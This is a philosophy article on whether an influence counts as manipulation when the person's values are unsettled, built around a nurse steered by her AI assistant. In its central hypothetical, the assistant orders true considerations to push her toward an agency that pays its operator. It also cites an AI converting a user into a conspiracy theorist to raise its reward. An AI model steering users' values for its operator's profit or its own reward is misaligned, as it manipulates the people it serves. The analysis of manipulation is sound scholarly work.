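# Manipulation When a Person's Values Are Indeterminate: The Missing Baseline Problem

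## What is the missing baseline problem?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what someone believes, wants or does, and philosophers usually distinguish it from both threats and open argument. Most definitions say that a manipulator leads a person away from something, such as the truth, good reasons or what she really wants. The missing baseline problem arises when her values are so unsettled that there is no fact about what she really wants, and so no baseline of that kind to lead her away from. The problem can arise with friends, teachers and doctors, but much of the recent writing on it concerns AI systems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that as these systems become more persistent and more personalised, they will unavoidably help shape what people come to want.

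A nurse has never settled how much her career matters to her compared with her home. She can stay where she is, take a promotion at a hospital in another city, or join a staffing agency that places nurses in senior posts around the country and pays the operator of her AI assistant a fee for each recruit. Over several weeks she asks the assistant what to do. In one version of this example, it starts with the ward she could run, the training, and the patients who would benefit. By the time it reaches the friends and the house she would leave behind, she has come to see herself as a person with a vocation and thinks they are worth giving up. In the other version, the assistant raises the same points in the opposite order, and she ends up devoted to her home and sees the promotion as a distraction. In both versions, if someone asks her at the end whether she approves of how she now sees things,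 she says yes.

Suppose also that everything the assistant tells her is true, that she hears the same considerations either way, and that she knows about the fee. These details matter because an assistant that hid the fee, for example, would leave her with a false belief, and one could object to that without knowing anything about her values.

The nurse is the *target* of the influence, and the assistant (or the company behind it) is the *influencer*. Her *values* are what she cares about for its own sake and uses to judge her options. They differ from her beliefs about facts, such as what the promotion pays, and from her preferences between particular options, such as preferring the promotion to staying put. (Many writers on AI use "preferences" to cover values too. Kanwal and Tran, for example, treat values as the most abstract of four layers of preference.) A *baseline* is the standard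 or state that an influence must move her away from to count as distorting her. Her values are *indeterminate* when no fact about her settles which of several rankings or weightings is hers.

### How manipulation differs from its neighbours

The manipulation at issue here is the everyday kind, such as guilt trips, peer pressure, exaggeration, and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on yours. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026). Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation, in Joseph Raz's words quoted in the entry, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes coercion by AI agents, which restricts a person's acceptable alternatives,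 from manipulation, which covertly undermines her decision-making. Nobody coerces the nurse, since all three jobs stay open to her on the same terms throughout.

What happens to the nurse is harder to distinguish from rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only when the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, and manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The nurse's case fits neither definition well. Each consideration would survive her scrutiny, and the assistant is honest about all of them. But the considerations alone do not explain why she ended up devoted to her career, because the same ones also led her to the opposite result. Researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the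 *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind by brain surgery, indoctrination or supernatural means. Some philosophers argue that living in a deterministic universe would be relevantly like undergoing it. The nurse changes far less. She keeps her memories and nearly all of what she cared about before, but one question that had been open for her is settled.

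One might reply that the assistant had to raise the considerations in some order, so there is nothing to complain about. People defend nudges, the small non-coercive influences that policymakers build into choices, in the same way. A surgeon, for example, has to state either the survival rate or the fatality rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not permit Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This is a good answer to the general defence, but it applies less easily to the nurse. Jones's rival wanted to get to his interview, which is a large part of why the shove harmed him, whereas the nurse had not yet decided what she wanted.

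### The argument

The problem can take the form of a short argument:

1. An influence on someone's values is manipulative only if it moves them away from a baseline.
2. The baseline must come from what she really values.
3. Sometimes no fact settles what she really values.

So, in those cases, nothing counts as manipulating her values.

Each premise has some support. People change one another's values all the time, through friendship, teaching and example, and most of this influence is harmless or good. Premise 1 offers a way to identify the bad cases. Premise 2 guards against paternalism. If the baseline came from somebody else's idea of a good life, an assistant could push the nurse towards that idea by almost any means and never count as manipulating her. The example stipulates that Premise 3 is true of the nurse.

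The premises do not fully establish that the assistant did not manipulate the nurse. She may have several candidate baselines, with nothing to select one of them. The career-first conversation would then move her away from some candidates and towards others, and there may be no fact about whether the assistant manipulated her. This weaker conclusion makes little difference to a regulator or a developer, because a rule against manipulation would still not specify which order the operator should use, or forbid choosing the order that brings in the fee.

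Many people will still feel that choosing the order to earn the fee is manipulation. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an early online essay on the subject, claims that asking for a person's "real" values is often the wrong question, as when survey answers flip with the order of the questions. It also warns that if contingent facts determine people's future values, a powerful enough agent can manipulate those values by controlling the facts. Both points are plausible. But if there were no real values to distort, we need to explain why such influence is manipulation and not simply one of the ways values form.

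Someone who wants to call the nurse's case manipulation has to give up a premise. One option is to deny premise 1 and define manipulation by facts about the influencer or the method. Michael Klenk, for instance, thinks manipulation consists in an influencer's disregard for whether the method reveals reasons to the target, and others think it consists in covertness. On such views it does not matter where the nurse started or finished. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen instead deny premise 1 because they think no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, which rules out a strict "only if".

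One could also deny premise 2 and take the baseline from outside the target's present values. The baseline could be the truth, her interests, the values she would have developed had the influencer done nothing, or her reasons for action (Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo all define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons). But there are many notions of a reason, as the encyclopedia entry points out. If the nurse's reasons to move or to stay depend on what she cares about, an account based on reasons needs premise 2 after all.

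A defender of both premises can still limit premise 3. Perhaps reflection would settle more than it seems to, in which case the nurse's true values are whatever she would endorse after enough thought. Or her values may be indeterminate only within limits. She has not settled how much career matters relative to home, but she plainly does not value money above both, and an assistant that brought her to do so would have moved her away from a settled part of her values.

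The last option is to accept the conclusion and describe what is wrong with the assistant's conduct in other terms. This gives up less than it first appears to. Sophie Gibert has argued that ethics can answer its important questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill has argued that it is often more useful to find the specific feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether it is objectionable. In the nurse's case, the obvious feature to examine is the fee.

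### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Premise 3 is about indeterminate values, but three other conditions can look like indeterminacy. The first is that a person's values are unknown. Suppose the nurse has always cared more about her home than her career, though neither she nor the assistant has noticed. The baseline exists even though they lack evidence of it. If the assistant leads her to put her career first, it has moved her away from that baseline, whether or not anyone finds out.

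AI researchers often model people this way. Even Kanwal and Tran, who mainly argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, define a target they call the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole interaction, which combines objective flourishing with the satisfaction of subjective preferences. The system cannot observe this target, so it has to estimate it. For the nurse, the objective part may well have a definite value. The subjective part is more difficult, because she approves of the result in both versions, and a more accurate estimate of her approval would not help the system choose between them.

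Values can also change over time while being definite at each moment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. They model such cases as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Their reward function, which scores what happens from the person's point of view, varies with the person's state of mind.

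Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which an AI system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any run of more than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted. If it uses only the scores Bob gives in his natural state, its best policy is never to expose him. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

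This is a hard problem, but it differs from the nurse's. Natural Bob has a definite view of conspiracy theories, and the system moves him away from it. One can dispute whether the earlier or the later Bob should have authority, but each has an answer. With the nurse, several answers have an equal claim at the same time, before the assistant has said anything. The two problems can occur together, and in both, the formal structure alone doesn't determine which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues stress this about their own problem, since someone can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence looks desirable.

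Records of what people say at different times may not separate the conditions either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of shifting judgments about who should receive a donated kidney, distinguishes legitimate changes of mind from random variation and recommends different technical remedies for each. The paper adds that a gradual shift may come from people constructing their preferences as they go, in which case the later answers are the well-formed ones and deserve more weight. That is sensible advice for someone who is working towards a view, but giving more weight to the nurse's later answers would only endorse the effect of whichever order the assistant happened to use.

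Asking which of her two possible outcomes is better informed doesn't help either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences that change through learning or reasoning from genuine value change, after which the new preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the old. The nurse does learn things, but she learns the same things in both versions, so neither outcome is better informed than the other.

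The remaining condition belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Anti-realists hold that there are no facts about what is moral or valuable independent of anyone's attitudes. Even if they are right, there can still be a fact about what the nurse values, because her attitudes may themselves be fully definite.

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* separates the two issues. In the fourth alternative, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but each person's reflection converges on values she can reasonably call her real ones. In the fifth, there are no such facts either, and reflection diverges, so where someone ends up may depend on the order in which she meets the arguments, or on whether she had a cup of coffee first. The nurse's predicament belongs to the fifth alternative. An anti-realist who accepts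 the fourth has no reason to think that anyone is in that predicament.

The same point arises in *constructivism*, a family of views on which normative facts follow from an agent's own judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* examines Sharon Street's version. On her view, a Caligula who coherently judged that he had reason to torture people for fun would really have such a reason. This result is notorious but determinate. Many conflicts within a person also have a definite resolution. Someone may judge that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life. If the chili contains nuts and she is allergic to them, the second judgment takes precedence because it is much more deeply hers. The problem arises when neither judgment is more deeply held, as with a diner who judges both that she ought to choose the soup over the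 salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. The paper argues that Street's view then implies that she has no reason for either choice, and presents this as an objection to constructivism.

The diner makes two contradictory judgments, while the nurse has not yet judged whether her career or her home comes first. In both cases, the indeterminacy comes from the state of the person's own attitudes. A moral realist could accept this, since the moral facts, if there are any, may well leave the nurse free to put either first. Premise 3 therefore has to be supported by evidence about people rather than by doubts about moral facts.

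## Do people ever lack determinate values?

Premise 3 needs evidence that real people's values are sometimes indeterminate and not merely unknown. Three well-known arguments bear on this, from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Charles Taylor and from the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. So do more than fifty years of experiments in which people's answers changed with how the question was asked.

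### Options on a par

Chang thinks two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation *parity*. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues for it with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. If they were exactly equal, any real improvement to the pie would make it the winner. So she adds whipped cream, enough that the pie definitely tastes better than it did. She may still find neither dessert tastier than the other, in which case the sorbet and the original pie were not equal after all. In general form:

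1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, A+ would be better than B.

The nurse can run the same test. Suppose the hospital slightly raises the salary for the promotion. She prefers the new offer to the old one but is just as torn between moving and staying. Then her options were not tied before the raise, and tossing a coin would have been a strange way to decide.

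One could reply that she simply doesn't know which option is better. If I can't tell which of two distant hills is taller, adding a shovelful of earth to one won't help me tell, but one is still taller. Chang answers that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now, so there is little room for a fact they don't know. That is convincing for desserts, but for weightier choices Chang relies on "practical certainty", which means being confident enough for what is at stake, and she accepts that higher stakes make it harder to reach. The nurse could easily be wrong about how she would feel about the new ward in five years. She is less likely to be wrong about whether her career matters more to her than her home, though as the previous section noted, people can be wrong even about that.

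Even if the argument works, it doesn't quite establish premise 3, because on Chang's view there is a definite fact about the two options, which is that they are on a par. Chang rejects indeterminacy as an explanation of hard choices. She argues that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. Others, including John Broome, find indeterminacy a more promising explanation than she does. If Chang is right, an assistant that convinced the nurse her career had been the better option all along would have given her a false belief. But on either view there is no ranking of career and home for the assistant to distort, so the dispute matters less for manipulation than one might expect.

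There is also a gap between how good the options are, which is Chang's subject, and what a person values. *An internalist approach to hard choices* (Wang 2024) shows one way to close it. Internalists about reasons hold that a person's reasons depend on her desires. If they are right, someone facing a hard choice desires neither option more than the other, nor both equally, so the parity is in her own psychology. A philosopher who thinks reasons don't depend on desires could accept everything Chang argues about careers and still believe that the nurse's desires are fully determinate.

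On Chang's view, a person whose given reasons run out can *commit*. She puts her will behind some feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which creates a reason she did not have before. Or she can *drift*, taking the option that is easiest or will please her parents without standing behind it. Chang considers both responses rational. According to Cheng's (2025) *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang added in a February 2025 talk at Oxford that our responses to hard choices determine what values we have from then on, and that a machine can predict a commitment but cannot make it for us.

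If that is right, some values come into existence when a person chooses. The nurse's approval at the end of the conversation then doesn't show whether she committed herself to her career or drifted into it because the assistant made it the easiest option. She could say she approves in either case.

### Putting a value into words

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor argues that when a person describes what she cares about, her interpretation of herself partly constitutes what it interprets. The words do more than label feelings that were there anyway. A good novel can show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of, and Taylor thinks we cannot draw a neat line between her new ability to identify the emotion and a new ability to feel it. But a description does not become true just because we think it is. We cannot make ourselves accept just any description, and other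 people sometimes judge, correctly, that one we have gladly taken up is inauthentic or wrong-headed.

Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, quotes a later example from Taylor's book *Cosmic Connections*. I am angry at something you did and take my anger for moral indignation. Then I realise I was really bothered by how bad your action made my inaction look. I have corrected a mistake, but my feelings have also changed, because I now experience them under the new description.

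The example counts against premise 3 as much as for it, because I was mistaken about my anger, so there was already something to be mistaken about. Taylor's later writing moves further in this direction. Meijer (2018) explains in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* that Taylor uses "strong evaluation" for judgments about the worth of our desires, such as the judgment that saving a drowning child is worthier than finishing an ice cream. By 1989 Taylor was describing the distinctions behind these judgments as independent of our desires and choices, and as standards by which we can judge them. Someone who believes this will not say that a person makes up her deepest values by describing them.

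Taylor does support a narrower claim. A person's half-formed concerns may fit more than one description about equally well, and whichever description she adopts will become partly true as a result. The nurse has spent years looking after patients, a house and a circle of friends. That history fits both "I have a vocation" and "my home comes first", but not "What I really want is money". The assistant could therefore give her a new value through its career-first conversation without telling her anything false, and without that value being a delusion. Taylor explains how this can happen, but how often two descriptions fit equally well is an empirical question.

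### What behaviour leaves open

AI researchers who want a machine to learn what people value often start from people's behaviour. Since people make mistakes, the machine has to infer both a person's reward function and her *planner*, which turns her aims into actions and includes all her biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether behaviour can determine both.

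They assume that the machine already has the person's complete *policy*, π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with that policy if p(R) = π. They then prove that every reward function has a compatible planner, because p can be the planner that outputs π no matter what reward function it receives. If a woman always takes the stairs, she may love stairs, hate them or not care, depending on what mistakes we assume she makes.

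The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of the thing in question. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants, at each moment, exactly what she then does, and always succeeds.
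- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always picks the worst action by her own lights.

Worse, any sensible explanation has a counterpart with exactly opposite values. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so −p and −R together produce the same behavior as p and R, and they take about as much code to describe. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones.

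The result matters for manipulation because their proposed definition of it also depends on a person's reward function. They propose that an AI system manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves that function very badly. If the nurse wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, her behaviour is always optimal and nothing could manipulate her. If the mirror-image explanation is true instead, an influence that looks like manipulation on the ordinary explanation may have helped her.

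None of this rules out a fact about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann refer throughout to a "true" decomposition of her behaviour, and their theorems concern what an observer can infer. To conclude that her values are indeterminate, one must also assume that only behaviour and simplicity could make it true that a person has one set of values and not another. The policy includes everything she would say in any interview, but it leaves out the process inside her that produces the behaviour, and what it is like for her. Most people think those things count, which is one reason nobody seriously wonders whether the nurse hates everything she pursues.

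A less technical part of the paper gives better support for premise 3. It suggests that an explanation of someone's behaviour is reasonable because it fits human judgments about who is being irrational, and those judgments vary. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, for example, people disagreed about the rational response to a standard puzzle about risky choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If a mistake is just what people would judge to be a mistake, and their judgment depends on which arguments they have heard, there may be several equally good ways to divide the nurse's behaviour into values and errors. This indeterminacy would be real, but it would extend only as far as sensible judges disagree, so it would not make her mirror image a candidate.

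### When the question changes the answer

The best-known experiments use gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had participants choose between the two bets in a pair and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a bigger one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give a pair from the study:

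| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Riskier | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | about $3.93 |

If people had a definite ranking of the two bets, they should give the higher price to the one they chose. Many did the opposite, choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates in all, varying whether participants gave buying or selling prices and whether they played for real or received an hourly wage. In the largest experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

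The finding has held up well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers playing for real money. They found reversals both for bets that would make money on average and for bets that would lose it. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the effect, but their results confirmed it.

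One student's answers help show that this is more than carelessness. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave him a choice between a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and another with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose three times and took the safe bet each time. When asked to price both bets, also three times, he priced the safe one at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. He therefore put a higher price on the bet he had rejected every time, whereas random slips would sometimes have gone the other way.

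What people will pay can also depend on numbers unrelated to the goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 MIT business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would pay a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered around two to three and a half times as much as those in the bottom fifth. For the keyboard, the averages were about $56 and $16.

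The size of this effect is much less certain than that of the gambling result. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the experiments, in which students stated how much money they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Even in the original data, the students as a group priced the rare wine above the ordinary one and the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their digits. They ranked the goods fairly consistently, and the arbitrary part was the dollar amounts. The most someone would pay for a keyboard is also very different from a value in the sense that matters here.

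Survey answers come closer to showing that people sometimes lack determinate values. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a poll of Americans from around 1950 about press freedom. When the pollsters first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the USSR. When the pollsters reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones.

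The usual explanation is that people want to be even-handed. After demanding access for their own reporters, they feel bound to grant it to the other side, and after refusing the other side, some feel they can't demand it for themselves. The same value, fairness, seems to guide people in both versions. It tells them to treat the two groups alike but not whether to let both in or keep both out, and for many of them that choice seems to have depended on which question came first. This case is closer to the nurse's situation than the gambles are. The essay allows that some Americans presumably had firm views about a free press or national security, and their answers may not have depended on the order.

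Some experiments deceive people about their own answers. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey of moral opinions. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that the state may monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it may not. The researchers asked participants to explain their answers. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier, and 69% missed at least one of the two changes. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". In a study during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same group altered people's answers on election issues to place them in the opposing political camp, and participants caught no more than 22% of the alterations.

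These induced attitudes can last at least a week. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in which people answered questions about the same issues again a week later. Their views had moved towards the false answers, which they had never given. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the false answer. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but those more involved in politics did not.

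The participants may still have had real opinions. To report that someone's attitude changed, the experimenters have to treat her original answer as her earlier attitude, and this looks more like distorting an existing attitude than filling a gap. She may also have trusted the paper in front of her more than her memory. Participants in the 2018 study caught about half of the false answers, so many of their opinions were firm enough to resist the manipulation. Where they missed a false answer, the evidence suggests that their original answer was easy to change, but they may still have had a weak but definite view.

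### Evidence of stability

Broad values look much steadier than answers to particular questions. Even Kanwal and Tran, in their review of the research, describe abstract values as relatively persistent. People in different cultures organise their values around a small set of shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. Most people who cared more than others about a given value at the start still did at the end.

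Values do change over longer periods. Older adults tend to give more weight to close relationships, and generations that grew up with more economic security hold different values from earlier ones. But a value can change while being definite at every moment, as with Alice and Bob in the previous section.

The retest results are good evidence against the idea that people have no determinate values at all. They are weaker evidence about conflicts between values, because retest correlations compare people with one another, and the questionnaires ask people how important security is to them, not how much achievement they would give up for it. Kanwal and Tran note that abstract values shape broad patterns of choice without determining particular choices. The nurse could give the same answers every year, rating both achievement and loyalty to friends highly, and her values could still leave open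 whether to take a promotion in another city.

Research on how choosing affects preferences is consistent with this picture. After people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the choice may not cause this change. If ratings are noisy measures of a fixed preference, the choice is further evidence of which way the preference leans, so the ratings can drift apart even if nothing in the person has changed. A meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021) of experiments designed to remove this problem still found an effect. According to Kanwal and Tran, choice changes preferences most often where the initial preference was weak or uncertain. We would expect this if choosing sometimes settles an unsettled preference and leaves most settled ones unchanged.

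### Noise, bias and indeterminacy

When someone's answers depend on how a question is worded, the cause could be noise, with her answers scattering at random around a definite value. It could be bias, where the wording pushes her answers away from a definite value in one direction. Or she may have no definite value.

Noise is a poor explanation of the gambling results, because the reversals mostly run in one direction and the student repeated his three times. Bias is much harder to rule out. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. If they don't adjust enough, the price of the riskier bet is too high, and the choice shows what they really prefer. But choosing also influences people, by making them give more weight to the chance of winning. To call either method biased, we need some reason beyond their disagreement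 to think that the other one measures the person's preference correctly.

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* makes a similar point about alcohol. It asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and responds by asking whether we want it to. That is too quick as a general answer, because there are often good grounds for discounting a condition. A drunk person misses things she would care about if she noticed them. The nurse, however, is sober and well informed in both conversations, and neither order of topics is a better guide to what she values. When equally good conditions give different answers, indeterminacy becomes the more natural explanation, though a defender of hidden values can always insist that one of the conditions happened to be the accurate one.

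The experiments also suggest that the indeterminacy has limits. The bets in the gambling studies had almost the same average value. If one bet had offered both a better chance and a bigger prize, hardly anyone would have reversed their preference. Chang limits parity in the same way. A bowl of sorbet may be on a par with a slice of pie, but a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice.

So premise 3 is most plausible when someone holds two values firmly, has rarely or never had to trade one against the other, and faces options that are roughly equal when both values are counted. Choices between careers, cities and partners are often like this. The premise is also plausible for questions a person has never thought about, including political issues that don't exist yet. It is implausible for her settled aversions, for comparisons where one option is better in every way she cares about,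 and for most of what retest studies measure.

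## Do truth, reasons or interests still supply a baseline?

Someone who denies premise 2 can look for the baseline in the truth, in good reasoning, in what the target has reason to do, or in what is good for her, rather than in her own values.

At least six accounts of manipulation can work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes definitions from Joseph Raz, Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin, Massimo Renzo and Anne Barnhill. Robert Noggle proposed another, now called the Mistake Account, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and returned to it in his book *Manipulation* (2025).

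| Account | Manipulation, in brief | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Perverting how someone reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals | The proper way of doing these things |
| Hanna | Intentionally using nonrational means that make her deliberation worse | How well she would otherwise have deliberated |
| Gorin | Influence that deliberately fails to track reasons | The reasons there are |
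| Renzo | Intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short | An adequate response to her reasons |
| Barnhill | Directly influencing her so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways typically or probably against her self-interest | Those ideals, together with her self-interest |
| Noggle | Getting someone to make a mistake | Sound beliefs and attitudes, and her own better judgment |

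### Lies and misleading truths

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that the new ward is fully staffed, when a third of its posts are empty. On Barnhill's account, her belief falls short of an ideal because it is false. On Noggle's account, she has made a mistake, and on Renzo's account, she is responding to a reason that doesn't exist. None of this depends on whether her career or her home matters more to her. The same is true of a lie about the salary.

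Her values do help explain why the lie about staffing matters. A lie about the colour of the staff room would also give her a false belief, but she would hardly care. Staffing affects how well she can look after patients and how tired she is when she gets home, so it matters to her however she ranks the two.

If truth is the baseline, it rules out misleading true statements as well as lies. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes several ways to mislead people with true statements. A politician whose plan will raise everyone's taxes says "some people" may have to pay more. A news channel reports one crime after another by members of a certain group, and viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal. The assistant could do the same with the nurse by mentioning that some nurses have stayed on the ward for ten years when most leave within one, or by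 quoting only the agency's happiest recruits. Either would leave her with a false belief about the job, and the facts about the job would be the baseline.

There are also facts about her. If her values really were unsettled, it would be false to tell her that she had always had a vocation without noticing, or that deep down she had always put her home first. An assistant could easily say something like this, because people like to feel they have discovered who they are. Hearing it could also change what she does next. If she knew she was making up her mind rather than finding out what it already contained, she might keep the question open for longer, or go through the considerations again in the other order. But the assistant in the example never says anything like this, and at the end she may believe only that her career comes first for her now, which is true.

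Omissions are harder to assess. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob about a question they have both agreed to discuss. She gives him accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but leaves out certain facts because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna still manipulates Bob. If that is right and her conclusion is true, then someone can manipulate a person towards the truth, so not all manipulation consists in moving people away from it. One could answer that Anna moved Bob away from something else, such as the opinion he would have formed from all the evidence.

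Neither standard helps decide whether the assistant manipulated the nurse. The assistant didn't lead her away from the true answer about how her career compares with her home, because there wasn't one. It also left nothing out, and only put the considerations in one order instead of another.

### Did she deliberate badly?

Raz's definition looks more promising, because it explicitly covers forming preferences and adopting goals. But perverting a process means making it depart from how it ought to go, so we need to know how people ought to adopt goals. One answer is that only rational persuasion should influence which goals they adopt. The order of topics would then pervert the process, since hearing about the patients first gives the nurse no extra reason to care about them.

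This condemns too much. The encyclopedia entry points out that people often use non-rational influences without manipulating anyone, as when they show graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of her own behaviour, or dress up for a date. The assistant also has to raise topics in some order, so any conversation with the nurse about her choice could pervert the way she forms her goals. One could broaden the notion of reason to include suitable appeals to emotion, and perhaps suitable ways of ordering topics. But we would still have to decide which ones are suitable, which is close to the question we started with.

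Hanna's definition avoids this problem because nonrational means count only if they make the target's deliberation worse. Deliberation can get worse regardless of which value someone ends up with. For example, the assistant could raise the subject only at the end of night shifts, distract her until she forgot that staying put was an option, or describe the same advantage in two ways so that she counted it twice.

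The career-first conversation has none of these faults, since it lasted several weeks and covered everything. It made her deliberation worse only if she thought too much about the patients or too little about her friends. How much thought each deserves depends on how much each matters, and if that depends on her values, Hanna's account doesn't provide an answer either.

Alan Ware's 1981 account of political manipulation describes the change more exactly. According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the things Ware says a manipulator may change include a person's values and the weight that her reasons carry in her decisions. The order of topics changed both. But both also change when people grow up or have children, so such a change is not a fault in itself. Ware adds other conditions, including that the target doesn't know or understand how the manipulator affects her choice.

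### Tracking and responding to reasons

On one reading of Gorin's definition, an influence tracks reasons if it would have pushed the person in another direction had the reasons been different. The assistant's operator picks the career-first order because of the agency's fee, and would have picked it even if the nurse had been certain that her home came first. So the operator's influence deliberately fails to track reasons, even if there is no fact about whether she ended up in the wrong place.

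This is the clearest case any of the six accounts provides for calling the fee-driven conversation manipulation. The operator differs from a friend who started with the patients because they came to mind first. Had the nurse made it clear that she cared more about her home, the friend would have talked about the move differently, whereas the operator would have carried on. This difference answers the possible objection that if the nurse's reasons favour neither order, nobody can track them, and the friend would be manipulating her too.

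However, the account succeeds only because it now measures how the friend and the operator would have behaved in other circumstances, not what happened to the nurse in these ones. Two friends who would both have adjusted could still start from opposite ends and leave her with opposite values, without either manipulating her. Gorin's account therefore provides no baseline for saying which values the nurse should have ended up with.

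Renzo's account focuses more closely on the person being manipulated. On his view, a manipulator exploits her ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it, so that her own deliberation serves the manipulator's ends. This fits the nurse's case well. She weighs the considerations and reaches a conclusion, and doing so makes her more likely to join the agency.

Renzo also requires that the manipulator aim to make her fall short, which she can do in two ways. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, but if her reasons to move and to stay don't settle the matter, neither choice is a failure of this kind. Or she may do what she has reason to do but for the wrong reason, which is possible even when her reasons don't settle the choice. If the assistant had got her to take the promotion to spite her sister, she would have chosen a reasonable option for a bad reason. In the example,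 though, she moves for the patients and the training, which are good reasons to move.

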